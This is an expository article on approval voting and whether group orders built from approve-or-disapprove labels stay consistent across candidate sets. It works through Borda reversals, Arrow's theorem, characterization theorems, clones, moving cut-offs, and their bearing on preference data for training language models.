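# Approve-or-disapprove labels and whether group preferences built from them stay consistent across candidate sets

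## What consistency across candidate sets means

A candidate is something that a group of raters judges, such as a person on a ballot, a job applicant, a comment on a website, a document or a response written by a language model. Each rater can rank the candidates from best to worst, choose the better of two at a time (a pairwise comparison), or approve or disapprove of each one. An approval label is one rater's approve-or-disapprove judgement of one candidate. A candidate set is the collection of candidates that raters see, compare or score together.

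Adding up approval labels is enough to produce a group order. A candidate's approval count is the number of raters who approve it. Its approval share is that count divided by the number of raters who judged it, which matters when some raters don't judge every candidate. In approval voting, the electoral version, each voter approves as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most approvals wins.

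A rater approves each candidate whose quality is above some cut-off. An absolute cut-off does not depend on the other candidates, as when a teacher passes every essay that earns more than 50 marks. A relative cut-off does, as when a teacher passes the better half of the class. With either kind, the labels do not show which of two approved candidates the rater likes more. They capture her full preferences only if those preferences are dichotomous, meaning that she is indifferent among all the candidates she approves and among all those she disapproves.

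A group's order of candidates is consistent across candidate sets if any two candidates keep their order whichever other candidates are present. When voters rank candidates, adding or removing one candidate can reverse the group's order of two others. Advocates of approval counting often claim that it avoids this problem.

### Why anyone wants it

Elections give a familiar reason to want this consistency. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives an example inspired by the 2016 Republican primaries. Of the voters, 40% rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 35% rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump. If each voter names one favourite, Trump wins with 40%. Without Rubio in the race, his supporters vote for Kasich, who wins with the 60% of voters who prefer him to Trump. Rubio is therefore a spoiler, a candidate who cannot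 win but whose presence changes the winner.

Companies that train language models have a similar problem, but their list of candidates is much less settled. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, trainers sample responses to a prompt from a model, ask people which ones they prefer, and fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. For pairwise comparisons, they usually use a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one candidate beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If A has score a and B has score b, A wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). In *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out that when raters disagree, fitting a single reward model to all of them is already a way of combining preferences, and a rather opaque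 one. They list approving and disapproving among the formats that trainers could use instead.

The model generates the candidates in this setting, so they change as training changes the model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites such shifts among the reasons for caution in applying theorems about voting to language models. Near-duplicate candidates are a particular problem because they can split the vote. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group choosing a restaurant, where 52% want the Chinese one and 48% want the Indian one. If someone lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant separately and its supporters split evenly, with 26% for each floor, the Indian restaurant wins a vote in which each person names a single favourite. Chatbot responses to one prompt may well include such near-duplicates, which are rare among restaurants.

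### Five raters and three candidates

A small example shows the reversal and how approval labels can avoid it. Suppose five raters value candidates A, B and C on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three raters | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Each of two raters | 2 | 10 | 3 |

One common way to combine rankings is the Borda count. With three candidates, a rater's first choice earns 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. A earns 2 points from each of three raters, for a total of 6. B earns 1 from each of those three and 2 from each of the other two, for a total of 7. C earns a total of 2, so B comes first.

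If C is removed and no rater changes their mind, A beats B by 3 points to 2, because each rater now gives 1 point to the better of the two candidates. With C included, B gains 5 points because all five raters prefer B to C, while A gains only 3 because three raters prefer A to C. This turns A's one-point lead into a one-point deficit.

With approval labels and an absolute cut-off of 5, the three raters approve A and B, and the other two approve only B. B has 5 approvals, A has 3 and C has none. Removing C doesn't change any of the labels on A and B.

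| | With C | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | B 7, A 6, C 2 | A 3, B 2 |
| Approval count, cut-off 5 | B 5, A 3, C 0 | B 5, A 3 |

A consistent approval result can still go against a majority. Three of the five raters prefer A to B, yet B wins by 5 to 3, even when A and B are the only candidates left. Those three raters approve of both candidates, so their labels don't record their preference for A. Someone who thinks that a majority should prevail between two candidates will consider the result wrong, even though it is consistent. One argument for B is that its values in the table add up to 38, compared with 34 for A. But those sums are meaningful only if one rater's 10 is the same as another's, which many economists doubt.

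The winner also depends on where the raters put the cut-off. With a cut-off of 7, three raters approve only A and the other two approve only B, so A wins by 3 to 2. With a cut-off of 1, all five approve both, so A and B tie. Removing C changes neither result, so an absolute cut-off keeps the order of A and B consistent, but it doesn't ensure that the order is right.

Some methods of training language models follow the Borda pattern. Direct preference optimization, for example, trains a model on pairwise comparisons without a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with enough data, this method orders responses by a normalized Borda count, which is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the response to an alternative drawn from those sampled for the same prompt. In the example, a random rater prefers B to a random one of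 the other two responses with probability 0.7, against 0.6 for A. Without C, the figures are 0.4 for B and 0.6 for A, so the order depends on what else the trainers sampled. Leaderboards that compare whole models have the same weakness, and somebody may exploit it there. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) measures how many places a model can gain under the Borda count through strategic nomination, the practice of entering candidates to help one's own.

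### Arrow's theorem

Replacing the Borda count with a cleverer way of combining rankings does not remove the difficulty. The reason is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns rules that take a ranking from each individual, ties allowed, and return a ranking for the group. In the version now standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, such a rule should meet five conditions:

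- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always returns a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everybody strictly prefers one candidate to another, so does the group.
- No single person is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always adopts.
- The group's order of two candidates depends only on how individuals order those two.

The last condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. With three or more candidates, no rule meets all five.

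Deciding each pair of candidates by majority vote satisfies IIA, because each result depends only on how raters rank those two candidates. But if one rater ranks the candidates ABC, a second BCA and a third CAB, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the group has no ranking. The Borda count always yields a ranking but violates IIA. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion for rankings, that avoiding dictatorship and similar rules requires giving up some of IIA.

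Arrow's theorem does not directly cover approval labels, which are grades on a two-level scale. When individuals contribute grades, IIA requires that the group's order of two candidates depend only on the grades of those two. Some rules, including counting approvals, then meet every condition. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that such grading was "not included in my theorem". But if people may differ greatly in what they require before they award a grade, the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a closely related impossibility result applies.

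### Three conditions that people confuse

IIA compares two states of opinion about the same candidates. The Borda count violates it. If C stays on the list but the two raters who ranked C second move it to last place, their ranking becomes B, A, C. A then leads B by 8 points to 7, whereas B previously led by 7 to 6. No rater has changed their order of A and B, so under IIA the group's order should not have changed either.

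Consistency across candidate sets is about whether group preferences stay consistent when the set of candidates changes but everyone's opinions stay the same, as in the earlier case where C disappeared.

Arrow (1950) contributed to the confusion in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* by motivating IIA with an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have filed their rankings. He argued that the officials should cross out the dead candidate's name and apply the procedure to the rest. He also gave an example with four candidates and weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Two voters rank them x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points to z's 8. Every voter ranks y below x, but if y is deleted and the weights become 3, 2 and 1, x and z tie at 7 points each.

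In both stories the candidates change and the opinions do not, which is the reverse of what Arrow's condition describes. The philosopher Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken his condition for another one; Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman disagreed in 1991. Arrow does draw the distinction in his paper, a few paragraphs after the example of the dead candidate, where he notes that IIA assumes a fixed set of alternatives and varies individuals' opinions of them. Later writers have not always kept to this distinction. Darlington (2017), for example, says IIA is violated when the winner may change on a recount after a loser drops out, which is a failure of consistency across candidate sets, applied only to the winner.

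Maskin connects the two conditions by treating a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last, since Arrow's framework has a fixed list of candidates. This works exactly for the Borda count. When the two raters moved C to the bottom, all five ranked C last, and A led B by 8 points to 7. A and B each earned five of those points for beating C, and subtracting them gives the 3 to 2 result of the contest without C.

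A rule can be consistent across candidate sets without satisfying IIA, or the reverse. Suppose a website computes Borda points once, for all three candidates, and then hides C from the page. B stays ahead of A whether or not C is visible, so the order is consistent, but opinions about C still decide it, so IIA fails. Now suppose a rule copies one rater's ranking when there are three candidates and a different rater's when there are two. For each fixed set the rule is a dictatorship and so satisfies IIA, but removing C can put A ahead of B.

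A further condition is that each rater gives a candidate the same label when the rest of the set changes. Neither IIA nor any other property of a counting rule can guarantee this. If a rater withdraws her approval of B once C is removed, the rule correctly counts the new labels, and the group's order may reverse even though her opinion of B's quality has not changed. This can happen with the five raters above if they use a relative cut-off. The approval result in the table stayed the same because the example stipulated an absolute cut-off.

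Not everyone considers a reversal a fault. Maskin argues that IIA is stricter than necessary to prevent spoilers and that it discards evidence about how strongly people feel. If a rater places C between B and A, the gap between B and A is probably wider than if C lay outside them. He proves this for an observer who knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the candidates. The example fits this pattern, since the two raters who put C in the middle have a gap of 8 between B and A, while the other three have a gap of 4. Maskin proposes a weaker condition, which requires the group's order of two candidates to stay fixed only if each person keeps the two in the same order with the same number of candidates between them.

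This is a good defence of the Borda count when the candidates are varied, but it seems much weaker when a machine has sampled them. If we add a near-copy of C that every rater ranks just below C, B's lead over A grows from 1 point to 3 (12 to 9, with 3 points for a first place), even though no rater feels more strongly about A or B than before. An observer who knew that the pool contained C twice would conclude nothing further from the second copy.

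Whether approval labels give a consistent order therefore depends on three separate questions. The first is whether the counting rule, given fixed labels, keeps two candidates in the same order whatever else is in the set, which is a mathematical question. The second is whether raters keep their labels when the set changes, which only experiments and records of real decisions can answer. The third is statistical. Raters seldom judge everything, so it matters whether a small sample of labels recovers the order that the full set of labels would give. If only the three raters had judged A and only the two had judged B, both candidates would have had an approval share of 100%, and B's lead would have disappeared without anyone changing a label.

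## What the theorems prove when approvals are fixed

Suppose every rater keeps the same labels whichever candidates are present. The labels then form a table with a row for each rater and a column for each candidate, where 1 stands for approval and 0 for disapproval. A candidate's approval count is the sum of its column. Adding or removing a candidate adds or removes one column and leaves the other sums unchanged. Ranking by approval count therefore puts any two candidates in the same order in every set that contains both.

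This needs no theorem, but it does require adding up each candidate's approvals without first adjusting any rater's labels. Equal cumulative voting makes such an adjustment by giving each rater one vote, divided evenly among the candidates she approves. Suppose three raters approve only A and two approve only B, so A leads by 3 to 2. Then C joins, and A's three supporters also approve C. Each of them now gives A only half a vote, so B leads A by 2 to 1.5, although no label on A or B has changed. Rescaling the labels this way brings back the reversals that approval counting avoids, though it may seem fair because it keeps generous raters from counting for more than strict ones.

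### The only rule that meets four conditions

Maniquet and Mongin (2015), in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, mainly ask which rules can turn dichotomous preferences into a group ranking and still meet conditions like Arrow's. They assume at least two raters and three candidates, and they require a rule to return a ranking, ties allowed, for every combination of dichotomous preferences. The inputs are preferences rather than labels, so the framework does not distinguish a rater who approves everything from one who disapproves everything, since both are indifferent among all the candidates. They use equal cumulative voting as an example of a rule that violates IIA.

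The rule has to meet four conditions:

- IIA: if every rater's view of x against y is the same in two situations, so is the group's.
- Anonymity: the ranking stays the same if raters swap preferences with one another.
- Pareto indifference: if every rater is indifferent between x and y, so is the group.
- Weak Pareto: if every rater strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.

Theorem 1 states that a rule meets all four if and only if it ranks candidates by approval count.

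Counting approvals meets these conditions. A rater who approves both x and y adds one to each total, and a rater who approves neither adds nothing. The gap between the totals is therefore the number of raters who approve only x minus the number who approve only y. The group's ranking of x and y depends on nothing else, so IIA holds.

That gap is also the margin by which x would beat y in a majority vote. So for dichotomous preferences, approval counting and majority voting give the same group ranking, which can't contain a cycle because it ranks candidates by their totals. Maniquet and Mongin credit Ken-ichi Inada with observing in 1964 that majority voting has no cycles for such preferences. The cycle in the previous section, with rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, requires raters who distinguish three levels.

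Peters (2021) points out in *Approval Voting*, a set of lecture slides, that even the Borda count picks the same winners as approval voting when raters have only two levels. Each rater gives a candidate one point for every candidate she places below it and half a point for every tie. If there are m candidates, she therefore gives each approved candidate exactly m/2 points more than each disapproved one, however many she approves. Two candidates' Borda totals then differ by m/2 times the difference in their approvals. The reversal in the previous section could happen only because the five raters had a middle level.

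The harder half of Theorem 1 is the claim that no other rule satisfies the conditions. The proof first shows that any rule satisfying them must treat all pairs of candidates alike. Suppose that raters compare x with y in one situation exactly as they compare z with w in another. In a third situation, let every rater compare x with y as in the first, and put z level with x and w level with y. By Pareto indifference, the group also puts z level with x and w level with y, so it must order z and w as it orders x and y. IIA then implies that the group orders x and y in the first situation as it orders z and w in the second.

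Next, Maniquet and Mongin show that a single rater's preference is enough to put x ahead of y when everybody else is indifferent. If it weren't, adding supporters of x one at a time would never put x ahead, so x would not be ahead even with unanimous support, which contradicts weak Pareto. They then show that if y is tied with x or ahead of it, and at least one rater moves towards y while nobody moves away, y must end up strictly ahead.

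For the remaining steps, first suppose that equally many raters prefer x and y, and that the two camps exchange preferences. Anonymity keeps the group's order the same, while equal treatment of the candidates reverses it, so the group must be indifferent. Now suppose that three raters prefer x and one prefers y, yet the group ranks y at least as high as x. If two of the three switch to y, then y must be strictly ahead. But this is the original situation with x and y exchanged, so the group should rank x at least as high as y, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any unequal numbers.

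Kenneth May proved a similar result for two candidates in 1952, showing that majority voting is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats candidates alike and responds whenever a voter moves towards one side. Theorem 1 extends this to any number of candidates, because the result depends on how many levels the voters have. *Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences* (Vorsatz 2007) similarly extends May's theorem to rules that pick winners. One of Vorsatz's conditions is strategy-proofness, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting her preferences.

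Approval counting is not the only rule that is consistent across candidate sets. Under another such rule, officials assign each candidate a bonus in advance, between 0 and n − 1 points for n raters, and add it to the candidate's approvals. Maniquet and Mongin use this rule to show that Pareto indifference does not follow from the other three conditions. As with plain counts, a candidate's total does not depend on the other candidates, but the rule favours candidates with larger bonuses. Dictatorship is also consistent. The case for counting therefore rests on fairness to candidates and raters as well as on consistency.

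### Candidates who drop out after the vote

Theorem 1 keeps the list of candidates fixed, as Arrow did. Sato (2014), in *A characterization result for approval voting with a variable set of alternatives*, instead supposes that people vote before they know which candidates will be available. When some drop out, officials could keep those original winners who remain, if there are any. Or they could ignore the first result and choose the winners from a second vote on the shorter list. Sato proves that approval voting is the only rule for which the two procedures always agree, provided that the rule also meets two basic conditions:

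- With a single voter, the winners are exactly the candidates she approves.
- If two separate groups of voters have some winners in common, those are exactly the winners when the groups vote together.

Arrow's example of the dead candidate is a case of this kind. With approval ballots, his remedy of crossing out the name works as he hoped. But Sato's second vote is a formal device in which each remaining candidate keeps the approvals it had in the first. If officials held an actual second vote, some voters might approve a candidate they had not approved before, and the theorem would not apply.

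Peters lists several conditions that each single out approval voting among the rules that meet Sato's two basic conditions and treat all voters equally and all candidates equally. One is that deleting a losing candidate never changes the winners. Brandl and Peters, in *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences*, give eight similar characterizations. Sato (2019), in *Approval voting and fixed electorate with dichotomous preferences*, characterizes approval voting for a fixed group of voters and a changing list of candidates, using strategy-proofness and four standard conditions.

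*Approval voting without ballot restrictions* points out that studies like these assume from the start that opinions come in a two-level format, and then examine how to combine them. They give good reasons to count approvals once they have been collected. But they don't compare approvals with rankings or scores as a way of finding out what people think, so they shouldn't be read as eight or ten independent arguments for collecting approval labels.

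### When the group's answer must also have two levels

Approval counts from five raters can sort candidates into as many as six levels, but many groups want only two. A journal, for example, accepts or rejects each paper. Theorem 2 of Maniquet and Mongin covers rules that, like the raters themselves, sort candidates into at most two levels. If such a rule satisfies IIA and weak Pareto, one rater must be a dictator.

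The natural choice for such a rule is to accept the candidates with the most approvals and reject the rest. If all candidates tie, the group is indifferent among them. Maniquet and Mongin give an example with two raters and three candidates in which this rule violates IIA.

| | Rater 1 approves | Rater 2 approves | Approvals of x, y, z | Group accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | x | z | 1, 0, 1 | x and z |
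| After | x and z | z | 1, 0, 2 | z |

When z gains an approval, the group goes from preferring x to y to ranking them equally. Yet rater 1 still prefers x to y, rater 2 is still indifferent between them, and their approval counts are still 1 and 0. The group preference changes because it has only two levels for three approval counts (2, 1 and 0).

Reducing them to two levels in some other way would not help, and the proof shows why. Call a coalition of raters decisive if the group strictly prefers one candidate to another whenever all the coalition's members do. By weak Pareto, all the raters together are decisive. Maniquet and Mongin show that if the output has only two levels, a coalition whose strict preference prevails once, with everyone else opposed or indifferent, is decisive in every case. This is not true of ordinary approval counting, where a single rater can put x ahead of y when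 the others are indifferent but not when they prefer y.

Suppose the smallest decisive coalition has more than one member. If it consists of Ann and Bob, let Ann approve only x, Bob approve x and z, and everyone else approve only y. Ann and Bob both prefer x to y, so the group accepts x and rejects y. If the group also accepts z, it prefers z to y, as only Bob does, so Bob alone is decisive. If it rejects z, it prefers x to z, as only Ann does, so Ann alone is decisive. Either way, a smaller coalition is decisive, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for a larger coalition split into two parts. The smallest decisive coalition therefore has a single member, who is a dictator. Under these conditions, the group copies the dictator's indifferences as well as his preferences.

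### What this means for a quota

A quota accepts every candidate that at least q raters approve. Conviction in a US impeachment trial, for example, requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Cato, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *Approval voting versus proportional threshold methods*, call rules of this kind certification methods, because whether one candidate passes has no effect on whether another does. A candidate's result depends only on its own column of the table, so adding or removing other candidates never changes it.

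Yet a quota has a two-level output. It satisfies weak Pareto, since a candidate that everyone approves passes and one that nobody approves fails, and with two or more raters it has no dictator. By Theorem 2, it must therefore violate IIA, and two raters with q = 2 are enough to show how.

| | Rater 1 approves | Rater 2 approves | Approvals of x, y, z | Group accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | x | x and y | 2, 1, 0 | x |
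| Case 2 | x | z | 1, 0, 1 | none |

In both cases rater 1 prefers x to y, and rater 2 is indifferent between them. But in case 1 the group accepts x and rejects y, while in case 2 it rejects both. The quota rule's result depends on whether rater 2 approves or disapproves of both, and IIA does not allow a rule to use that information.

The example needs z because with only x and y, rater 2 would approve everything in case 1 and nothing in case 2, which the framework treats as the same preference. A quota may give different verdicts in the two cases, so it is a function of preferences only if no rater approves everything or nothing. Maniquet and Mongin note that both of their theorems still hold without such raters if there are at least four candidates.

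None of this makes a quota inconsistent across candidate sets. It violates IIA only when IIA applies to preferences. The previous section's version for grades lets the group's order of x and y depend on the grades of both, and a quota satisfies that version. Most people would also want the order to depend on grades, since two acceptable papers and two hopeless ones are different situations for a journal, even if the referees can't choose between the papers in either pair.

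A quota is more sensitive than a ranking by count to how strict the raters are, because it compares each candidate's count with a fixed number. A change in strictness that affects two candidates' counts equally preserves their order, but it can still cause either to fail the quota. For example, if rater 2 becomes stricter and moves from approving both x and y to approving neither, each candidate loses one approval. Their order by count stays the same, but x may now fail the quota.

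Accepting only the most approved candidate has the opposite weakness. In case 2, x would win by one approval to y's none if z were absent. With z present, x ties for first place and would lose if z had one more approval. The ranking by approval count is consistent across candidate sets, but a candidate's chance of acceptance still depends on its competitors.

Cato and colleagues describe two more differences, both of which concern raters rather than candidates. The first arises when the threshold is a share of the raters. If 6 out of 10 raters approve a candidate, it passes a 60% threshold. If an eleventh rater arrives who disapproves of everything, the candidate's share falls to about 55% and it fails. The newcomer does not change the order by approval count.

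The second difference appears when two groups of raters combine. A candidate that fails a share threshold in both groups also fails it in the combined group, but a candidate that loses an approval vote in both groups can still win in the combined group. Suppose one group gives 2 approvals to x, 3 to y and 0 to z, and another gives 2 to x, 0 to y and 3 to z. Candidate x loses in each group but wins overall, with 4 approvals against 3 each for y and z.

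### Near-duplicates

People who can enter candidates can often enter near-copies too, which voting theorists call clones. Clones can split the first-place vote, as the restaurant's two floors did in the earlier example, but they can also help the original candidate.

In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), 62 voters prefer a to b and 38 prefer b to a, so a wins the Borda count by 62 points to 38. If a clone of b enters and every voter ranks it just below b, then b beats a by 138 to 124, because b gains a point from all 100 voters while a gains one only from the 62 who prefer it.

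Approval counting avoids both problems if voters label the clone as they label the original. If 62 voters approve a and its clone, and 38 approve b, the totals are 62, 62 and 38. A clone of b would also get 38. In general, as Peters notes, a clone wins exactly when its original does, and adding it changes nothing else.

The condition on labels matters because if 28 of the 62 voters approve only a and the other 34 approve only its clone, b wins with 38, as it would if each voter named one favourite. Voters might split their approvals this way even if the two versions are clones in the usual sense for rankings. In the strict definition that Conitzer and colleagues give, two candidates are clones if every individual who prefers one of them to some third candidate also prefers the other to it, and vice versa. No third candidate can then come between them in anyone's ranking, but a voter can still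 place the approval cut-off between them and approve only one.

Delemazure, Faliszewski and colleagues (2026) define perfect clones in *Detecting Approximate Clones under Approval Voting* as candidates approved by exactly the same voters. They expect almost none in real elections, except perhaps those with very few voters, so they measure how far two candidates are from being perfect clones by counting the voters who label them differently.

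If d voters label two candidates differently, the candidates' approval counts differ by at most d. So if a candidate trails the leader by 10 approvals, an imperfect clone of that candidate can overtake the leader only if more than 10 voters label the clone differently from the original. Adding the clone cannot change the order of the existing candidates as long as their labels stay fixed, however voters label the clone.

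This protects well when there is one winner, but not when there are several. If a group keeps the ten most approved candidates, ten perfect clones of the favourite will take all the places. Delemazure and colleagues raise a related concern about participatory budgeting, where residents vote on which city projects to fund. Under the usual rules, a well-organized group of voters can win a disproportionate share of the money. Looking for approximate clones among the funded projects may help a city notice this.

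They also warn that a missing approval may not mean disapproval. Some of these ballots list more than 100 projects, and a voter may not have looked at most of them. Two obscure projects can then seem to be near-clones because almost nobody approved either.

### Horn's case for approval voting

In *Three Unique Virtues of Approval Voting*, Walter Horn (2024) defends approval voting as a way of finding out what an electorate wants. He assumes an ideal world in which voters follow the instruction to vote for every candidate they minimally approve of and no others. He argues that approval voting then satisfies IIA, prevents manipulation through the order in which a legislature votes on proposals, and avoids majority cycles.

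Horn is right that approval voting avoids cycles, but it does so by leaving out the ranking information that creates them. Suppose three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB. If the first two approve only their favourites and the third approves C and A, then A wins with two approvals. We can make B or C win instead by moving the approval cut-offs, without changing anyone's ranking.

His argument about the order of votes has a similar limitation. He imagines a legislature choosing between a large tax rise, a small one and none. Members who oppose any rise can first vote to replace the small rise with the large one, then defeat the large one with help from members who would have accepted only the small one. A single approval vote on all three options removes this tactic. In Horn's preprint, the small rise wins such a vote with 296 approvals, against 293 for no rise and 232 for the large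 one.

Those totals include 165 supporters of the large rise, although the example has only 132. If 99 of the 132 also approve the small rise and the other 33 also approve no rise, the small rise wins by 296 to 260. But if 66 approve each, no rise wins by 293 to 263. Horn says that a very small change would flip the result. Holding a single vote prevents anyone from manipulating the sequence, but whether the compromise wins still depends on where voters happen to set their cut-offs.

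Horn considers a voter who approves three of six candidates for mayor. If someone she likes much better enters late, she may stop approving some of the three. If all three drop out, she may approve one she had rejected, to keep some say in the election. Horn accepts that approval voting violates a principle that forbids such changes, but he denies that the voter is irrational.

He imagines a foreign power holding a parent's family captive. The captors offer to kill both children, kill one, or send the family home to lasting poverty. The parent approves only of going home to poverty. If the captors also offer to send the family home with lifelong wealth, it seems reasonable to approve only of that.

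This is a convincing defence of the parent, but it doesn't make the group's order consistent. Although the parent sincerely follows Horn's instruction both times, the label on going home poor changes, so the group's order can change too. In a note, Horn reports a warning from Jack Nagel that this "sets up the possibility of manipulation through agenda control", meaning somebody could add or remove candidates to change the result. The theorems exclude this possibility only because they hold the labels fixed.

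Another common objection is that dichotomous preferences are rare. Someone who approves of three restaurants usually has a favourite among them. Dichotomous preferences are a more plausible assumption when the question has a right answer, such as whether a sum is correct, than when people judge the quality of an essay.

The objection does not affect the basic argument for consistency. If the labels stay fixed, column sums stay the same however many levels raters have in mind. Sato's 2014 theorem is also about ballots rather than preferences. But without dichotomous preferences, the count can go against a majority, as it did among the five raters in the previous section, and voters may gain by withholding approval from a second choice. Peters concludes that few guarantees about approval voting remain.

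Dichotomous preferences also give raters a reason to keep their labels fixed. If a rater has only two levels of preference, the cut-off belongs between them, and a new candidate on either level gives her no reason to move it. A rater with three or more levels must choose where to put the cut-off, and she may move it when a new candidate appears.

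## What the theory says when the cut-off moves with the set

The theorems for fixed approvals don't apply if raters choose a new cut-off for each set of candidates. The group's order can then change even though no rater's ranking does.

### One ranking, several sincere ballots

An approval ballot is sincere if the voter prefers every candidate she approves to every candidate she doesn't. Endriss uses this standard definition in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots*. A voter who ranks A above B above C can sincerely approve A alone, A and B, or all three, although approving all three has the same effect as not voting. With m candidates she has m sincere ballots, one for each place where she can cut her ranking. Endriss quotes the political scientist Richard Niemi's complaint that this choice "almost begs voters to behave strategically", because even a voter who wants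 to be honest has no clear instruction to follow.

Brams and Fishburn (1978), in *Approval Voting*, prove that approval voting is the most sincere of the single-ballot systems that don't ask for rankings. Endriss shows that with three candidates, a voter who knows everyone else's ballot never gains by voting insincerely, though with four she occasionally might. But sincerity doesn't keep a voter's labels fixed, because she can sincerely approve A and B in one election and only A in the next.

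### Indeterminate or responsive

In *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988) object that the same sincere voters can produce every possible result, and they give an example with fifteen voters.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | A, C, B |
| 5 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, B, A |

If every voter approves only their favourite, A has 6 approvals, B has 5 and C has 4. If some voters also approve their second choice, B can rise to as many as 9 and C to 15, but A stays at 6 because the other nine voters rank it last. Saari and Van Newenhizen conclude that any outcome is possible, which is true except for the order A, C, B. A has exactly 6 approvals and B has at least 5, so C's total cannot fall between them. With twice as many voters of each kind, all six orders are possible.

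Saari and Van Newenhizen prove that with three or more candidates, there are electorates in which approval voting can produce every strict order without anyone changing their ranking. A stronger theorem covers changes in the candidate set. For any choice of majority winner in each pair of candidates, there is an electorate that has exactly those majorities but whose approval order for every set of three or more candidates could be anything. Voters can choose a new cut-off for each set, so the order in one set puts no limit on the order in the next. They point out that if voters repeatedly drop the last candidate and vote again, the final result need not be related to how they rank the candidates.

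These theorems establish that such electorates exist, and that small changes in the number of voters of each kind don't remove the effect. They don't imply that every electorate is like this. Suppose each of the five raters from the first section, three of whom rank A, B, C and two B, C, A, approves at least her favourite and never her last choice. Then A gets exactly 3 approvals, B gets between 2 and 5, and C gets at most 2, so A beats C wherever the raters put their cut-offs. The order of A and B depends on how many of the three raters who rank A first also approve B. A leads if none do, they tie if one does, and B leads if two or three do.

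Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, replied that this flexibility is a virtue because it lets voters express how strongly they feel. A voter who likes her second choice almost as much as her first can approve both, and one who can barely tolerate her second choice can approve only the first, though a ranking would be the same in both cases. Simulations by Lehtinen (2008) support this reply. He measured how often the winner was the candidate with the highest total of voters' utilities. Approval voting did well under every assumption he made about voters' behaviour, and better than voting for a single favourite.

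The reply seems right about a single election. If the three raters valued B at 1 instead of 6, we would want their ballots to change. But ballots may also depend on who else is on the list, not only on how much voters value the candidates they are judging. If they do, the flexibility that Brams and colleagues defend will make the group's order inconsistent.

### Cutting at the average

Suppose each of the five raters approves the candidates she values above her average for the set. The three who value A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0 have an average of about 5.3, and the two who value them at 2, 10 and 3 have an average of 5. Removing C raises both averages.

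| | Average with C | Approves | Average without C | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three raters | 5.3 | A and B | 8 | A |
| Each of two raters | 5 | B | 6 | B |
| Approval count | | B 5, A 3, C 0 | | A 3, B 2 |

With C present, B leads A by 5 to 3. Without C, A leads B by 3 to 2. The order reverses, just as it did under the Borda count, even though nobody approves C and nobody has changed her mind about how good A or B is. The three raters still value B at 6, which is above average when C is in the set and below average when it is not.

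If a rater's average over m candidates is μ and she values the removed candidate at c, her new average is μ + (μ − c)/(m − 1). Removing a poor candidate therefore raises the cut-off, and removing a good one lowers it. In a set of 100 candidates, a single removal moves the cut-off by only 1/99 of the gap between c and the average, so it changes the labels only of candidates that were already very close to the cut-off. Removing the worst 50 at once could raise the cut-off much more.

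Oddly, the worse C is, the more it helps B. The three raters approve B only if they value C below 2. If they valued C at 3, their average would be about 6.3, so they would approve only A, and A would lead B by 3 to 2 with or without C. So someone who wanted B to win would do better to enter a very weak candidate than a mediocre one. Approval counting also loses its protection against near-duplicates, because each extra copy of a weak candidate lowers the average.

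Using a different relative cut-off for the larger set can't guarantee a consistent group order if raters always approve exactly one candidate when only two remain. A rater who uses the average as her cut-off does this unless she is indifferent, since one of the two must be above their average and the other below it. An approval vote on two candidates is then a majority vote, so the order of a larger set is consistent only if it agrees with the majority on every pair. No order can do this for the three raters in the first section, whose majorities form a cycle. Whatever they approve when all three candidates are present, removing at least one of the candidates will reverse the order of the other two or break a tie between them.

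### Why a voter might do this, and what polls change

Cutting at the average can be the best strategy for a voter who wants the best result. One more approval for B affects the winner only if B is tied with another candidate for first place or one vote behind. For each of the three raters who value A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0, approving B may gain 6 if B is that close to C, but may lose 4 if B is that close to A. A rater who thinks the two cases are equally likely should approve B. If C withdraws, only the possible loss remains, so she should stop approving B.

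Suppose a voter considers a near-tie for first place equally likely between any two candidates, and ignores three-way ties. Approving a candidate then improves her expected outcome if she values that candidate above the average of its rivals, which is the same as valuing it above the average of the whole set.

A voter who knows from polls that some near-ties are more likely than others should use a weighted average, in which each rival counts in proportion to the chance of a near-tie with it. When two candidates are well ahead, this is close to approving everyone she prefers to the expected winner, and also the expected winner if she prefers it to the expected runner-up.

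We can apply this rule to the example with fifteen voters. In the first poll, voters name their favourites, and A leads with 6 to B's 5 and C's 4. The nine voters who rank A last respond by approving both B and C, so in the second poll B and C tie on 9 and A has 6. The contest now seems to be between B and C. A's six supporters also approve C to keep B from winning, the other nine go back to approving only their favourites, and C leads with 10 to A's 6 and B's 5. Now A looks like C's main rival. A's supporters drop C, the five who like B best add C, and the totals become 9 for C, 6 for A and 5 for B, after which further polls change nothing.

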